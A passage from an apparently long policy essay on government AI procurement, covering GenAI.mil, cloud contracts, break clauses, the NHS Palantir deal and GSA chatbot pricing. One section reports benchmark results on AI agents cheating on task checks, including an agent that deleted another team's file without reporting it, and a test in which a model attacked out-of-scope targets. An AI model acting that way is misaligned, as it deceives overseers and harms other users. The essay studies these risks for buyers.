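In September 2026 DISA asked for bids on a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, again open to several suppliers. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) lists the tasks suppliers must perform. One is to let the military move data and applications into and out of their clouds in standard formats. Another covers programming interfaces and connections to other clouds. These terms address the Navy's problem more directly than adding a fifth or sixth supplier would. Moving an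 application may still take a lot of work, because an application built on one company's database can depend on features that no standard format carries over.

This core contract is open only to very large US cloud companies. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that DISA wants to buy cloud services from companies beyond the big four.

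### Three models on GenAI.mil

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its site for commercial AI. Google's Gemini had been the only model there for almost nine months. The delay was at least partly due to security testing, which took months for ChatGPT, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three can now handle sensitive unclassified information.

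*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". That seems achievable for simple tasks, since someone who asks Gemini to summarize a policy can paste the same request into Grok and compare the answers.

Saved work is harder to move between suppliers. The military's version of ChatGPT includes projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular job. OpenAI expects staff to use them for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. If an office builds 50 of these, it has to recreate and test them in Gemini or Grok before it can leave ChatGPT, even though all three are on the same site. GenAI.mil could therefore end up like JWCC, with offices able to choose easily among suppliers for new work but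 tied to their current supplier for older work.

It is too early to know. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how many people use each model, or how many have switched. Because Gemini had a head start, researchers could check whether its regular users tried the other models in the following months. If most did, and some moved their routine work, the site would be preserving a real choice. If nearly all of them stayed with Gemini, that could mean either that switching was hard or that they liked it.

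### Choice of supplier and variety of norms

When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with one supplier, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would join. Anthropic's two bans ended the plan to add Claude, so the site grew to three suppliers instead of four, without the company that had insisted on the strictest limits.

A multi-vendor requirement preserves the buyer's choice of supplier, but it doesn't necessarily preserve a variety of safety norms. If three companies all accept an "any lawful use" term, an office can switch from Gemini to Grok to ChatGPT without changing the rule on what it may do with the model. Switching could still add or remove a technical safeguard, since OpenAI says it can monitor and block uses of its models in the cloud.

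Competition can also weaken a supplier that wants limits on how its model is used, because low switching costs help an agency avoid safety limits just as they help it avoid price increases. Suppose an agency values unrestricted use of a model at 30, and replacing the supplier would cost it 60. If the supplier insists on limits, the agency does better to accept them. If a second supplier is already in place and switching costs only 10, the agency does better to leave. The supplier knows this and may readily give up the limits.

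Hegseth used this kind of pressure when he cited other vendors to Amodei, but the Pentagon then needed months to replace Claude in Maven. The next threat to switch vendors will be more credible because the alternatives are already installed.

But an agency with alternatives can also demand more. If it values an outside safety test at 30 and its supplier refuses, it can again leave at a cost of 10. An agency that would have to pay 60 to leave would stay and go without the test. The engine competition supports this argument, since the Air Force got better warranties as well as lower prices once Pratt & Whitney had a rival.

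Both arguments are right, because competition gives the buyer more of whatever it asks for. The Air Force asked for reliability because it had spent years flying with engines that stalled. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders asked for fewer limits on use. A later secretary who wanted stricter testing could use the same three suppliers to get it, and would have more bargaining power than with one, but a multi-vendor requirement doesn't give anyone a reason to want stricter testing.

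A buyer that wanted to preserve different norms would have to plan for them separately. It could accept different limits from different suppliers and give each supplier work that its limits allow. The Pentagon came close to this in July 2025, when it made separate agreements with four companies and accepted Anthropic's bans. But staff would have to know which model they could use for each job, and a commander might find the best model unavailable for an urgent one.

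### How much the models differ in cheating

Changing the model can change how safely the system behaves, even under identical contract terms. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a task's checks by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

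*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for many of the 20 models and describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
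| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

If these rates held in ordinary work, an office that gave an agent 1,000 tasks a month would see 8 cases of cheating with the first model and 509 with Grok 4.7. The real numbers would probably be lower, because many everyday tasks offer no tempting shortcut, but the gap is still large enough that an office should not treat the two models as interchangeable.

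Smaller gaps deserve less weight. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the tests cannot reliably rank it against a model at 3 or 6 percent. Cheating is also hard to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so software can detect when an agent takes one. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

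The scores don't describe GenAI.mil either. All three companies on the site are in the table, but the military may use different versions of their models, with different instructions, filters and tools. Much of the work there is chat and document drafting, which gives a model fewer chances to cheat than running commands on a computer does.

The three Google models differ from one another by more than 50 percentage points. An office that switched between Google models could therefore see as big a change in behavior as one that moved to a competitor. A multi-vendor requirement does not address this, because the supplier stays the same.

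A buyer also can't assume that newer versions are safer. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, so a customer may see fewer attacks than the testers did.

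The best choice of model also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. An office that uses agents to read email from strangers might reasonably care more about these attacks than about cheating. Choosing a model on the cheating score alone could make the office more vulnerable to them.

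### When a second supplier is a real alternative

**Common interfaces.** The F-16 could take either engine, so the Air Force could change each supplier's share of orders every year without needing a different aircraft for each. The AI equivalent is a platform where several models can use the same records, permissions and automated tasks, and where staff can export their saved instructions and projects. GenAI.mil has a shared entry point, but that meets only part of these requirements. The government can impose the rest more easily before thousands of people have built custom tools.

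The buyer also needs its own tests. The Air Force engine office wanted companies to show that an engine was durable before it went into service, and it had years of experience in judging the results. An agency should likewise be able to run the same questions and tasks on both suppliers' models, and to repeat them whenever either supplier releases a new version. If a supplier owns the tests, the agency may lose them when it leaves that supplier, which is when it needs them most. Public results such as Gray Swan's can help an agency decide what to test, but Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so the agency can't simply rerun them on the version it has bought. The tests also have to cover safety, because an agency that checks only accuracy could switch to a model that scores the same but cheats ten times as often.

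As the second supplier, GE got 120 engines in the first order, enough to keep a production line going and build up a record in service. JWCC's guarantee of $100,000 kept a company on the contract but gave it no such record. An AI supplier has many other customers, so it doesn't depend on government orders to stay in business as an engine maker's fighter line did. But without real government work, it lacks security approval, connections to the agency's data, and staff who know its model's mistakes.

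This should cost much less than a second engine. For the imaginary agency described earlier, rewriting and testing one automated workflow for another model would cost $10,000. Setting up the ten most important workflows to run on both models would cost $100,000, and retesting all ten on a new version would cost $40,000 each time. The agency would also have to pay for security approval and a second subscription for some of its staff. Going nine months without any model would cost it $7.8 million in lost time, although ten working backups would prevent only part of that loss.

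## 1976 to 2026: What expiry dates and break clauses preserved

Even an agency with a working backup can renew its main supplier's contract for years without comparing the two. Lawmakers and buyers have tried to prevent this by setting a date in advance. They use four methods, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunset clause in a law** | The rule or agency lapses | State licensing boards |
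| **End date of a contract** | The contract ends, and the buyer needs a new one | The $1 chatbot subscriptions of 2025 |
| **Option to extend** | The contract ends, although the buyer could have prolonged it on agreed terms | NHS England's data platform |
| **Break clause** | The contract continues | A seven-year contract that the buyer may leave after three |

A break clause is the weakest of the four because the supplier stays in place if nobody acts. US agencies have a broader right to end most ordinary contracts for convenience at any time, but that right sets no date by which anyone must decide whether to continue. Unused break clauses leave little public record, so there is less evidence about them than about the other three.

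### State agencies with an end date

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. Under it, regulatory agencies would close on set dates unless the legislature renewed them after a review. About 35 states followed within several years. In Colorado's first round, lawmakers examined about a dozen agencies and closed three small ones, and the reviews cost far more than the closures saved. Roughly a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws.

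Texas has kept its system since 1977 and reviews most agencies about every 12 years. Lawmakers have closed fewer than one in ten of the agencies reviewed and merged a similar number into other bodies. Most of the rest survived with changes to their powers or management. The expiry dates have therefore led lawmakers to revise agencies much more often than to end them.

If closing something would cause immediate trouble, officials will usually find a way around its expiry date, as they did twice in Texas after renewal failed. In 2017, a bill to extend the Texas Medical Board and four other agencies died amid disputes over unrelated legislation, and the governor called a special session to save them. In 2019, lawmakers failed to renew the state plumbing board. The governor kept it open with emergency powers he had claimed after a hurricane, and the legislature renewed it in 2021.

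A sunset clause should work better for an AI purchasing rule than for a medical board, because agencies could keep buying AI if the rule lapsed. But good rules can lapse as easily as bad ones. If a testing requirement expired while lawmakers were busy with other matters, suppliers could stop providing test evidence the next day.

### Britain's limits on technology contracts

In January 2014, the British government ruled out technology contracts worth more than £100 million unless there was an exceptional reason, barred automatic extensions, and limited new hosting contracts to two years. Ministers wanted to end their reliance on a few large suppliers with very long deals.

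The largest of those deals, the tax authority's Aspire contract with Capgemini, was due to end in 2017. The authority took some of the work in-house but kept Capgemini on other parts until 2020.

The two-year limit on orders through G-Cloud, the catalog from which British public bodies order cloud services, also loosened. Later versions allowed extensions, and from 2022 an order could run for three years with an optional fourth. There was a sensible case for the change, because two years is a short time to recover the cost of moving a large system.

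Even the original limit did not make data easier to move. An agency could comply by placing a new order with the same company every two years. In 2025, Britain's competition regulator found that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers changed supplier in a year. That figure covers private customers too, and some of them were surely satisfied, but it suggests that frequent renewal dates alone do not lead many customers to switch.

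### NHS England and Palantir

In November 2023, NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, chose a group of companies led by Palantir to supply its Federated Data Platform. The software connects records that hospitals keep in different systems so that staff can, for example, match patients waiting for surgery with free operating theaters. The contract was worth up to £330 million over seven years.

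In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) explains that NHS England committed itself to only the first three years, from March 2024, with options to extend. Politicians and campaigners used "break clause" to mean the choice not to extend in March 2027. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it was leaving.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) called in June for the government to use the break clause to leave the contract and either build a replacement or find a British supplier. In October, the government agreed to write a strategy against lock-in but would not say what it would do about the contract, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

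On November 16, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would stay until 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the government plans to start a new tender in the second half of 2027 and expects it to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the tender would favor open standards. He did not say whether Palantir could bid. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have told Palantir its contract was ending but chose to continue it.

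Hegarty is right about the law, but in practice the choice had become very narrow. An 18-month tender would have had to start by September 2025, nine months before the committee called for the break, just to produce a signed contract by March 2027. By November 2026, leaving on time would have meant switching the platform off or replacing it within four months.

The new timetable is also tight. An 18-month tender starting in July 2027 should finish around January 2029, about two months before a two-year extension would run out, but if it starts in December 2027, it would finish in June 2029, after the extension had ended. Unless the 18 months includes moving hospitals to the new system, ministers may need another extension, and the original contract allows for up to seven years in total. Stan adds that an independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, will deliver its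 final report in 2029, probably too late to influence the tender.

The case meets the first condition for lock-in, because NHS England chose Palantir in a competition. It probably meets the second, though this hasn't been measured. Each participating hospital trust has its own version of the platform, so many organizations would have to switch, but NHS England and Palantir say the contract has safeguards against lock-in. Whether the case meets the third condition is unclear. Frith said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology", but NHS England also says the platform is improving care. Because of the 2027 date, the government promised a competition, which it might not have done under an uninterrupted seven-year contract.

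### What happened to the $1 chatbots

The nominal-price subscriptions that GSA arranged in August 2025 are a quicker test. The deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all due to expire on September 30, 2026, and none of the three left the program.

| Product | What happened | Price afterwards | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | New deal from October 1 | 50 percent off usage | December 2028 |
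| **Claude** | One-month extension, then a new deal | 40 percent off usage | January 2029 |
| **Gemini** | Two extensions | Still $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

These prices and dates come partly from *Buy SI*, GSA's price list, which uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". Grok and Perplexity were still at their original low prices in late November.

Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the Gemini offer expired on Sunday, November 15, and that GSA's website showed a new end date two days later. If a deal can lapse and return that quickly at the same price, agencies have little reason to treat the next end date as final.

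OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and neither requires a minimum purchase. OpenAI also waived its usual fee of $15 per user a month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). These terms make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier gradually. It can send half its work to another model and pay the first supplier about half as much, without waiting for a contract to end.

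It also makes bills harder to predict. Suppose an agency has 1,000 users, of whom 950 each use $10 worth of tokens a month at list price and 50 run agents that use $1,000 worth each. At half price, the agency pays $357,000 a year, and those 50 people account for 84 percent of it. Under the old schedule price, 1,000 ChatGPT users would have cost $191,000. Wilkinson (2026) quotes a similar warning from the analyst firm Forrester in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

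The year of low prices seems to have had the effect suppliers hoped for. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that use of Claude at federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, though it gives no starting figure. The new discount also covers the company's programming interface, so agencies pay less for a kind of use that makes them dependent on the supplier in ways a chat subscription mostly does not.

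Tillipman had predicted that agencies' bargaining power would "not survive renewal". Discounts of 40 and 50 percent for more than two years suggest that GSA kept some of that power, probably because it was negotiating for the whole government with several competing suppliers. But the suppliers set the list prices, and large private customers may get discounts too, so it is hard to tell how good the deals are.

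The expiry dates mainly reopened negotiations over price. GSA said the OpenAI agreement includes GSA's AI terms for protecting government data, but the announcement mentions no new safety test or comparison with other models. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes GSA's page, lists a duty to report usage and savings to GSA and a checkpoint after one year to assess progress, but no consequence if progress is poor. Agencies could still have compared products privately before renewing.

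### From prototype to production

Some first agreements for military AI can lead straight to bigger ones when they end. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July were other transaction agreements for prototypes. The law governing these agreements lets the Pentagon follow a prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition. The two main conditions are that the Pentagon used competitive procedures to choose the company for the prototype and that the company completed the prototype successfully.

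Under Pentagon guidance, a project counts as successful if it meets its main technical goals, meets the measures written into the agreement, or produces an unexpectedly good result that justifies production. None of these requires a safety test unless the agreement includes one.

The conditions do have some force. In 2018, the Pentagon planned a production agreement worth up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, a small company that had built a prototype for moving software to the cloud. Oracle protested in February, and the Pentagon cut the ceiling to $65 million in early March. GAO still upheld the protest because the original agreement had not provided for production and the prototype was not finished.

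Anthropic said its 2025 award would last two years, which would take it to July 2027. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI gave an estimated completion date of July 2026. It is not publicly clear whether any of the four awards has led to production. If one does, a company outside the original group might never get to bid, even if it had released a safer model since 2025. GAO found that agencies used agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules to develop more advanced AI, so this risk matters more for powerful systems.

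This shortcut makes sense because a company that has proved its product works should not have to wait two years for another competition, and fewer companies would build prototypes if a rival could win the production work. The Pentagon can also compare the four prototypes first. For safety to count in that comparison, officials would need to include safety results in the definition of success before the work starts.

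### Why renewal is the easy choice

When a contract reaches its expiry or break date, the incumbent supplier usually knows the most about the system. Its staff know which records are unreliable and which connections break, while a rival must guess when pricing a bid. NAVSEA estimated that rebuilding its system on another cloud would take at least 36 months. If its contract also lasted 36 months, officials would have to decide on the first day whether to leave.

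An agency also needs money to switch. It can renew a contract from its existing budget, but the hypothetical agency in the earlier example would need $2.68 million to change models. US agencies generally prepare budget requests well over a year ahead, so an office that first considers leaving six months before its contract ends may have the legal right to leave but no money to do so.

Renewing also carries less personal risk for the official. Few people will blame an official for keeping a product that staff like, but whoever ordered a change is easy to blame if the new system fails. Cancelling a chatbot without replacing it can also create new risks, because some staff will probably paste the same documents into a personal account. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved.

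Expiry dates are still useful despite these problems, because renewal lets agencies deal with AI added after they signed the contract. The Federation of American Scientists notes that states acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts that now include it. It recommends requiring a factsheet on the AI at each renewal as well as at the original award, which would at least make the agency find out what AI it was buying.

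### Whether short contracts discourage safety work

Suppliers can reasonably object that they won't invest in safety for a customer who may soon leave. Suppose a supplier must spend $900,000 on monitoring designed for one agency, and it makes $300,000 a year from the contract. With a one-year contract and an even chance of renewal each year, it can expect to earn $600,000 in total, so the monitoring would lose money. A firm three-year contract would cover the cost, and any renewal would bring a profit.

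This argument applies best to work that only one agency can use, because a supplier can spread the cost of broader work, such as making its model harder to trick, across all its customers. A longer contract also doesn't guarantee that the supplier will spend anything on safety, and an agency that can't leave has less power to complain. The Air Force bought fighter engines one year at a time in the 1980s and still got more reliable ones, although it had paid for much of the development itself.

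A fairly simple remedy may be for the agency to pay for special safety work as a separate item and keep the tests and monitoring tools when it leaves. The supplier then doesn't need a long contract to recover the cost.

The speed of AI progress is another argument for short terms. *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies* (Bennet, 2026) reports a Transportation Department adviser's estimate that model capabilities double about every seven months. At that rate, they would grow more than fourteenfold during OpenAI's 27-month deal. The estimate is rough, but a safety test officials chose at the start could easily be out of date by the end.

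### A timetable that leaves time to leave

An expiry or break date can force a real decision only if the agency could either continue or stop using the system. The timetable below counts back from the end of a three-year contract, for an agency that uses one AI model through a platform it will keep.

| Months before the end | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| **24** | The agency requests money for a possible move and reserves it for that purpose |
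| **18** | The supplier exports all records, saved instructions and automated tasks, and the agency loads them into another system |
| **15** | The agency reviews its safety terms and invites bids, including one from the incumbent |
| **12** | The agency runs the same accuracy and safety tests on the incumbent's model and at least one other |
| **9** | A named official publishes a decision to stay, move or stop, with reasons |
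| **9 to 0** | If the agency is moving, the new model gets security authorization and both models run side by side |
| **0** | The old contract ends |

The trial export should come early so there is time to fix any problems it reveals. If 12 of 40 automated tasks fail in the other system, the agency has more than a year to rewrite them, and it can estimate its switching cost better than it could from any supplier's promise.

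If the official has not published a decision by month nine, the agency could also lose the right to extend the contract for a full term. It would still need one short extension for emergencies, perhaps three months, at a price set in the original contract. Otherwise, officials would face the same pressure as the Texas governor and improvise. The limit of one matters because repeated extensions would make the expiry date mean as little as Gemini's did.

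Replacing a large platform takes much longer. NHS England expects its tender alone to take 18 months, so it would have to invite bids at least two years before the contract ends to leave six months for the move. Agencies can shorten the move by requiring open formats and testing exports every year. This would cost money even if they kept the same supplier, and a small office with a chatbot and no custom tools could reasonably skip most of it.
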